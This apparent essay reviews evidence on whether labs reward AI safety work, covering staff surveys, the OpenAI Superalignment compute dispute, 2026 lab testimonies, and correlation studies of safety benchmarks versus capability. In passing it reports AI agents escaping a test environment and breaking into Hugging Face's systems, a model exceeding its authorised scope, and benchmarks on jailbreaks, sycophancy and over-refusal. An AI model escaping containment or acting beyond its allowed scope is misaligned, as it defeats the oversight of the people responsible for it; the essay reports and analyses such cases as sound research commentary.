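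Jae, another interviewee, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae was partly complaining about safety reviews. If a company blocks a product's release without telling the people working on it what to fix, they lose their chance of promotion and learn to dread the review. A clear list of requirements would reduce this penalty without weakening the review.

In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as a problem, while 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like and 46% said they lacked resources or tools. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since 27% reported no problems, which brings the total with the 77% to more than 100%. Even so, incentives don't seem to be most respondents' main concern.

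Their behaviour fits the incentive explanation better. While 47% had taken steps to protect private data and 43% had taken a training course, only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Protecting data and taking a course rarely delay a launch, but audits and adversarial testing need staff and time that somebody more senior has to approve.

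Smith and colleagues also found that committed leaders, written principles and written policies were each associated with all eight practices they examined, while clear incentives were associated with six. The biggest association was between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. The researchers describe this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). If 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%, which is about nine times the original 5%.

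That would still be a huge effect, but only about 43 people in the survey had done any adversarial testing, so the estimate is very uncertain. The policy may also not have caused the testing, since a company might write a policy and hire testers because its product is risky. The respondents worked in industries from retail to manufacturing, and only half were product managers. The survey is therefore better evidence about ordinary companies that use AI than about the few that train the most capable models.

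### What volunteers' accounts leave open

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Senior managers frequently resist proposals for such work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Participants in some studies said colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose projects with more resources, which is close to direct evidence that incentives shape careers.

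Most of the studies share a weakness, which makes their number less persuasive. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. If the people who agree to such interviews are unusually frustrated, more interview studies will repeat the same error.

It is unclear whether the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed were unusually frustrated. The researchers contacted over 150 people, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the interviews may have missed some of the worst stories. Contented people may also have seen little point in taking part. Those who did take part also reported good experiences, and generally described product teams as agreeable and willing to help.

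A more basic difficulty is that people in many jobs think their employer undervalues their work. An engineer who maintains old code, or one who makes software usable for blind people, might well say that launches get all the credit. To show a penalty for safety in particular, a study would have to compare the promotions of safety staff with those of equally experienced people doing other work without an obvious launch. That would require promotion records, which companies have but interviewers usually don't.

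Malone-Gawu's (2025) doctoral dissertation on bias in AI, *Beyond the Algorithm*, also reports that organisations put speed ahead of ethical reflection. It adds little evidence, because the sample is small and the dissertation gives its size as nine in one place and eleven in another, but lists ten participants. Several were founders or consultants, who have no manager to promote them. One participant described successfully building ethics checks into a fast development process, so the group didn't agree that speed always comes before ethics.

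Studies that return to the same people are more useful for judging change. In their review, Deng and colleagues describe one in which a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and found that they thought AI ethics had become more important. Across the wider literature, companies have created more specialised jobs and written more formal policies, but staff still report that responsible AI teams are much smaller than the teams that develop models. The review's main finding is unflattering to industry, although five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which might have made them more generous.

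### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In frontier labs, access to computing power may matter as much as promotion. The best-known dispute over it concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

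Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

The same people told Fortune that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, an even split of 20 units over four years would have given the team only about 4 units by the time its leaders left. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking its promise. This vagueness makes a breach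 hard to prove, and it made the promise much less useful to the researchers who depended on it.

Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record on releasing models safely. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more deeply across its research. Spreading safety researchers among other teams can help, because they are present when people make decisions about a model, and the interviews on responsible AI suggest that early involvement matters. But spreading them out also removes the separate budget that would let anyone check how much computing power safety gets.

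The case is good evidence that safety research could go short of chips even after a public promise. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI penalised safety work in particular, because chips were scarce and other teams there may also have been short of them. The accounts come largely from people who had left or wouldn't give their names. The team also mostly researched future systems, and a team building a filter for the next product might have got chips more easily.

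The people involved did not necessarily suffer as much as the project. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on severe risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. High pay does not guarantee that safety staff will get the chips or time they ask for.

### Testimony from the labs in 2026

In September 2026, current and former employees of frontier labs said on video that the labs value people who develop new models more than people who urge caution. Palisade Research, a non-profit, collected the testimonies and shared them exclusively with Reuters, according to Seetharaman's report, which Reuters translated into French as *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*. The speakers included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works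 on alignment at OpenAI.

Palisade warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, and the project exists to take worried researchers' concerns to the general public. It had no reason to look for an engineer who had built a classifier and been promoted. The videos are therefore evidence that some people with direct experience of the labs believe the complaint, but not of how common it is. Several of these people were willing to be named and to show their faces when they described their concerns.

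A less partisan interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), reports similar findings. Participants from frontier companies described huge commercial incentives and an environment built around rapid gains in capability. They also said that the labs tend to attract "deep believers" from academia. If so, many employees may celebrate new models out of conviction, and changing promotion rules wouldn't affect what they admire.

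Safety features that protect a lab from its own models may be especially easy to neglect. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The incentives described in the interviews suggest a reason, though this is a guess. A filter on a public chatbot is part of a launch and protects the company from embarrassment, whereas a monitor on a model that only employees use has no customers and no launch date. The monitor may also slow down the colleagues whose approval its builder needs.

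### Pauses, staff moves and a weaker pledge

Labs have also made expensive decisions in favour of safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). After another incident in September, it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

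Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The shelved release is the strongest evidence that launches don't always take priority. Staff at OpenAI ran the tests and reported a result that nobody can have wanted, and the company gave up a major product because of it. A safety team whose findings can stop a flagship model has more power than almost anyone in the earlier interviews.

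Anthropic's decision to move 150 engineers off products is harder to interpret. It is a real sacrifice, but customers want reliability and privacy anyway, and security protects the company's own property as well as the public. Only some of those engineers will have built explicit safety features. Their next reviews also matter, because if the engineers who stayed on products get promoted sooner, others will be slower to volunteer next time.

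These decisions changed what the companies did, but they don't prove that the companies changed what they reward. People interviewed by Rakova and colleagues had already described organisations that acted mainly under outside pressure, and a break-in at another company creates a lot of that pressure. Signs of a lasting change would include promotion criteria that count safety work, a protected share of computing power, or a safety team that gets what it asks for in a year without a scandal. No such change has become public at either lab.

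Anthropic had also weakened a written commitment a few months before the incidents. Its earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's defenders can reasonably argue that if Anthropic paused on its own, a less careful developer might take the lead. But a safety researcher at Anthropic who wanted a delay could previously cite the pledge, and now has to convince the company that its competitors are far enough behind.

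The competition looked close in September 2026. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, and that Chinese companies had produced competitive models. The labs also feared that agreeing to slow down together would break competition law. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

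In late November 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relayed an Axios report in which staff at both companies accused management of putting the race above safety. Disgruntled staff are not a representative sample and may want more caution than any company would accept, but they should have been among the first to notice if the summer's incidents had clearly changed what managers value.

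### Building a feature and raising a concern

The interviews and case histories contain far more evidence of penalties for employees who say that a model isn't ready than for engineers who build classifiers. A classifier gives the company something it can release and advertise, while an employee who says the model isn't ready is asking the company to give something up. Penalties for raising that objection are not evidence of penalties for building classifiers.

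Sam, who left a large technology company for a non-profit organisation, told Ali and colleagues that loudly calling for things to slow down was risky because the normal process had no place for it. Many of their participants also mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper criticised a technology that mattered to Google's business and added no safety feature to it, so the case is weak evidence of how Google would have treated someone who built one.

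OpenAI's exit agreements are a clearer example of a penalty. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that the clause should never have existed, and the company released former employees from it. Even an unused threat can keep people quiet, but this one applied to departing employees whether or not they had built safety features.

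Individual dismissals are harder to judge. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. He said one of the reasons was a memo he had sent to the board about poor security. OpenAI said he had leaked information and that his security concerns had nothing to do with the firing. An outsider can't tell which account is right, and a company that wanted to punish a critic would probably give some other reason.

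By September 2026, people at the labs were speaking much more openly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested. That was expensive for him, but it wasn't a punishment by Anthropic. The Irish Times quotes a group chat in which Anthropic employees welcomed his posts, and one said he had only made public what they had all been saying.

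Others spoke out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports. Nanda and Ceron Uribe were still working for their labs when they appeared in Palisade's videos. Voicing alarm publicly evidently doesn't lead to automatic dismissal, at least for respected researchers at a time when their chief executives are saying similar things. Objecting to a particular launch may be riskier for a junior engineer. Many employees still preferred encrypted chats and private dinners, and some formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which may make objecting safer because employees can do it together.

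The Straits Times' *To slow down or not* describes Coxon's resignation as part of a "growing exodus" of safety-focused scientists. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives models most of their abilities, so his departure is poor evidence of how labs treat people who build safety features. The claim of an exodus also needs figures to support it, because researchers often move between AI companies. The departures would suggest a penalty only if safety staff were leaving more often than their colleagues.

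In many jobs, though, building safety features is hard to separate from raising concerns. Dave started the AI ethics initiatives at his previous company, work that is close to building a safety feature. He left because he would also have had to tell everyone to stop if he found a problem just before a launch, with no protection if they blamed him. Companies that punish people for delivering bad news will also struggle to find people willing to build the checks that reveal problems.

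## The suspicion that safety work is capability work or publicity

Even when a company backs its safety researchers, outsiders may refuse to give them credit. Some say the work only makes models more capable, and others say that companies talk about danger to sell their models. Honest researchers lose funding and esteem if these suspicions are wrong, but if they are right, some companies have been getting credit they didn't earn.

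### Safetywashing and two related charges

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. The word comes from "greenwashing", which means making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is. Suppose a company trains a larger model, which repeats fewer falsehoods because it is more capable, and announces a safety advance. The model may well be better, but the company would have made the same improvement anyway to sell subscriptions.

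Ren and colleagues think safetywashing can happen without any intent to deceive, and suggest three causes. Readers tend to treat anything by a well-known safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from people who fund safety. Ren and colleagues don't measure how common these causes are. But all three depend on somebody already rewarding work labelled "safety", so widespread safetywashing would suggest that people reward the label, even if they don't reward building safety features.

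A separate criticism is that safety work accidentally speeds up AI development, even when researchers describe it accurately. A training method might reduce harmful answers but also make chatbots so pleasant to use that investors fund more powerful ones.

The publicity charge is about what companies say about danger. A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone may be trying to impress investors, or to bring about regulations that hurt competitors, even if every safety feature the company builds works perfectly.

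### How the correlation study works

Ren and colleagues' 2024 study is the main attempt to detect safetywashing by measurement. For language models, their method has five steps:

1. Test a set of chat models on twelve ordinary capability benchmarks and put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating.
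3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's value on it is its capability score.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale if necessary so that a higher score always means safer.
5. Rank the models by capability and again by safety, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

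Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 100% if the two orders are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For the 26 chat models, the first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation in capability scores, so one number per model summarised most of the differences in their scores.

Here is an example with five models and two capability benchmarks. All the numbers are invented.

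| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Capability score | Moral quiz | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.70 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 55 | −0.78 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.42 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 0.50 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 2.40 | 80 | 50 |

With only two benchmarks that rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model A's rescaled scores are −1.22 and −1.17, so its capability score is −1.70. The moral quiz ranks the models in the same order as capability except that B and C are swapped. The sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is therefore 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For attacks resisted, Σd² is 24 and the correlation is −20%. This suggests that the quiz is another capability test and that resistance to attacks measures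 something else.

Five models are far too few for a real study, because small samples can be badly misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that one safety measure had a correlation of 85% with a test of general knowledge across their first nine models, but only 16% across 20 models.

### The results in 2024

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. These are some of their results for chat models:

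| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used to study human supervision of AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
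| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on safety. This is almost true by definition for WMDP, which lowers a model's score for correct answers about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security.

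Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They didn't simply favour their own benchmarks, since Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, had helped to create both ETHICS, which came out badly, and WMDP, which came out well. The study also earned ordinary academic credit through its publication at NeurIPS.

The 40% threshold is a convention, and the sample is too small to show which side of it some benchmarks fall on. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2% to 68%. By the same rough calculation, the true value for Chatbot Arena, measured at 62.1%, could be as low as 31%, while TruthfulQA's would stay above 60%.

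The results help defend explicit safety features against the charge of safetywashing. Refusal training and filters are supposed to stop jailbreaks and keep dangerous knowledge from users. More capable models tended to score worse on benchmarks for resisting jailbreaks and withholding dangerous knowledge, so an improvement in those scores is hard to dismiss as a by-product of greater capability. The charge is much stronger against work on truthfulness, moral knowledge and general preference training.

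The choice of measure can also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Let p be the share of questions a model gets right and c the confidence it always states. One common measure, the Brier score, then has two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measures calibration. The second part depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 80% confidence scores 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, which is better because lower scores are better, even though this model is worse calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part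 alone. A company could therefore advertise better calibration when it had only improved accuracy.

### Repeats on newer models

The 2024 sample contained models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now very old. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably or barely separated them. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another.

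They also checked, for each pair of benchmarks, whether they could predict a model's individual answers better by assuming a separate ability for each benchmark or one ability for both. When both benchmarks tested capability, assuming separate abilities improved predictions by only 0.012, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The improvement was the same when they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, so ethics benchmarks still seem to measure mostly the same thing as capability tests.

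Refusal was different. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, and modelling separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062 when the team paired a refusal benchmark with one for over-refusal. These patterns appeared in models from both before and after October 2024. The 2024 study's broad conclusion, including the part that favours refusal features, has therefore held for a newer generation of models.

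Companies don't seem to have changed their habits much since Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting, as a safety result, a version of the bias test BBQ that mostly measures reading comprehension. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman at a gym and asks which one is strong, when the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in companies' announcements of new models, and that it was more closely related to reasoning than to other bias tests.

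Their study also suggests a weakness in the method. Benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and several of their capability benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so some of the correlation may come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

Wang and colleagues used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to examine safety tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with their general knowledge, but the correlation was only 16% for accuracy on the safe records alone. The test's official score is even less reliable, because a program that always answered "unsafe"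 would have scored higher than five of the 21 models.

An incompetent agent can also look safe, because it may fail to complete a harmful task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tried to separate safety from incompetence in eight agents that operate phones. General capability had a correlation of 90.6% with one of the paper's measures but only 23.9% with its measure of conditional safety. Eight agents is a very small sample, but the gap is another reason to ask which measure a developer chose before giving credit for the score.

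### Does a correlated score deserve credit?

The argument for withholding credit goes like this:

1. If a safety score rises with capability, it will rise without any safety work.
2. Work deserves credit as safety work only if it makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been.
3. So work that raises such a score deserves no credit as safety work.

The first premise treats a correlation as a cause. The companies with the most capable models also have the most money for safety training, and that training could be what raises the score. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection by also testing base models, which haven't yet gone through the training that turns them into chatbots. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, which safety training can't explain. The premise therefore looks fairly safe for TruthfulQA, but it would need to be checked separately for each of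 the other benchmarks.

I would expect most people to accept the second premise, but it needs a date attached.

More capable models might solve a problem in three years, but a method that solves it now protects people in the meantime. Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers are scarce and should work on problems that larger models won't fix. That is good advice about what to study next, but it doesn't show that solving the problem earlier was worthless.

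Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a correlation across models can't show that a method adds nothing. Suppose a new training method adds 15 points to every model's moral quiz score in the invented example. The models stay in the same order, so the correlation is still 90%, even though the method improved every score. To find out what a method adds, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it, as the experiments on the safety tax did.

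Ren and colleagues know about this safeguard but don't trust people to keep using it. They say that early researchers who tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, and that later researchers gradually stopped using them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, training a bigger model may be the easiest way to score higher on it. This is a good reason not to compare companies' safety by such a benchmark, but it doesn't justify denying credit to a student who ran a controlled experiment.

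### The dispute over preference training

Training from human preferences (RLHF) is the most disputed case, because it rewards clever answers as well as harmless ones. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are consistent with this, but they were measured for two benchmarks, not for the training method. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method improved the answers in a way that size alone had not, and the dispute is over whether to call that improvement safety.

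In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He says that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with this approach, such as models learning to give answers that look good but are bad. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same technical ingredients.

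Paul Christiano's critics in the AI safety community say that RLHF, which he helped develop, made models more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous ones closer. Christiano replies that other people would have developed it before long. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have hidden how capable models already were, leading to a more sudden jump later. His "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

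Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published the post, thought this was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had as much effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface and to the public's late discovery of how good language models had become. They then found they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

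Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. The comparison relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, which may also have differed in other ways from chatbots trained with RLHF.

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano deserves less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for making it safer. He answers that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. The dispute therefore depends on how large each is, and both sides are only guessing.

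Christiano's position is closer to that of Ren and colleagues than it appears. He denies that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and says that researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses. By that standard, the early work on learning from human judgement has a decent claim to credit as safety research, but a company using the same method to raise its Chatbot Arena ranking does not.

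### Who says the warnings are publicity

People with very different politics make the publicity charge. On the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case in a business magazine. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, called the labs' talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

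David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the regulatory charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the supposed strategy is to frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which removes competition from start-ups and open-source models.

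Competitors also accuse each other of using safety as publicity. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* notes that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that as well. Either both companies were marketing or the restriction had a real purpose, so Altman was poorly placed to call only Anthropic's a stunt.

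Much of the evidence for this suspicion is about timing. In June 2026, both companies announced that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, and they were also warning about AI that could design its own successors. But they were releasing new models every four to six weeks and raising money almost continuously, so nearly any warning would have come at a convenient moment.

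The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites psychological studies going back to the 1940s, which found that people can be more persuasive if they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to a sceptical audience. The studies show that frankness about danger could help a company, but they don't show that the company planned it that way. The article also notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and that nothing terrible followed its release.

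There is also evidence that fear is bad for business. Fast Company cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents said AI's risks weren't worth its potential benefits. In the Fortune report, another critic of Amodei complained that his warnings were making business difficult for AI companies and increasing opposition to data centres. Warnings might still impress investors while alarming the public, but people who call them a brilliant sales pitch should explain why so many potential customers are put off.

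### How the accused answer

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply. He begins with experts who have nothing to sell, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. He also points out that company leaders were worried before they had companies. In 2013, when Dario Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate about how to deal with the danger. Some people have also risked a lot of money to speak freely, including Kokotajlo, who could have lost $2 million of equity when he left OpenAI.

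These facts are strong evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to raise their share prices, but weaker evidence about how companies use it now. Amodei could have been sincerely afraid in 2013 and still approve an advertising campaign in 2026 because fear attracts investors. The survey measures what researchers believe, so it can't establish why a particular company made a particular announcement.

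Anthropic's own answers are less detailed. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that building good AI includes being honest about both its risks and its benefits. The Decoder reports that he also stressed Anthropic's refusal to do business with firms linked to the Chinese state. The refusal loses the company sales, but it also fits the administration's policy, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere.

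The details of proposed laws are better evidence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to crush start-ups would probably want a law that covered them. A defender of Sacks could reply that the threshold might fall later, or that publishing a safety plan is easy for a company that already has one. The second reply has some force, because the law would then be less work for Anthropic than for a careless competitor of the same size.

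*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both companies' later replies. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. OpenAI's is the better answer, because pausing training requires a much greater sacrifice than making a statement.

### What a sincere developer could do

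An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere developer is more likely to take it than an insincere one. This is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × P(action if sincere) / P(action if insincere)

Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would publish an essay about danger, publishing one raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 53%. If 40% of sincere developers but only 5% of insincere ones would cancel a profitable launch over a safety problem, cancelling raises it from 50% to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they show why essays persuade so few sceptics.

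Conditional promises are also weak evidence of sincerity. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced models, provided that no competitor took advantage of it. Daily Sabah says observers widely thought this condition nearly impossible to meet soon. An insincere company could safely make such an offer because it would probably never have to keep it, but a sincere company might also set the condition, since pausing alone could give a less careful competitor the lead.

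Limiting access to a model is harder to judge because it gives up some revenue but can make the product seem more impressive. Anthropic also still let selected companies, such as Apple and Amazon, use Mythos. But the claim about danger can be checked, because Anthropic said that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and the makers of those systems can confirm whether the flaws were real and serious. If they were, Anthropic had a good reason to restrict access, regardless of the effect on its image.

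A sincere developer can test its claims about a safety feature in ways that might prove them wrong. It could name the benchmark before training, whereas an insincere developer would rather choose one afterwards from those where scores had risen. The sincere developer could also compare the same model with and without the feature, publish how many harmless requests the model refuses as well as how many harmful ones, and let outsiders rerun the test and publish their findings without its permission.

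People can judge a safety feature without knowing the developer's motives. A filter that stops 95% of attacks does so whether the company built it out of conscience or to reassure shareholders, and its engineers deserve credit either way. Motive matters more for promises about the future, because a company that only wants to look safe may drop a feature once people stop watching.

Critics also influence developers' choices. If they dismiss both an essay and a cancelled launch as marketing, a company's reputation gains no more from cancelling the launch than from publishing the essay, even though cancelling costs more.

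## Divisions, status and the choice of safety topics

People who want to prevent harm from AI disagree about which harms matter most. The AI ethics community works mainly on bias, accountability and harms that systems already cause, while the AI safety community worries more about future catastrophes. A safety feature that impresses one community may not interest the other, and each awards funding and recognition in its own way.

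### Measuring the divide

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how separately the two communities work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including three that specialise in ethics or safety. They listed 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model discard those that weren't really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

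They then gave each paper a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched

A paper that scores 1 counts as pure safety, one that scores 0 counts as pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Authors get their labels from the combined scores of their papers.

| Label | Papers | Authors with two or more papers |
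|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| All | 6,442 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller linked every two of these 4,564 authors who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same camp, a measure called homophily. If people had chosen co-authors at random, overall homophily would have been about 51%. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

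A small number of people and papers connect the two camps. About 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links that crossed the divide fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. They call this structure fragile, but 400 people are about 9% of the network, and losing the best-connected 9% would damage collaboration in almost any field.

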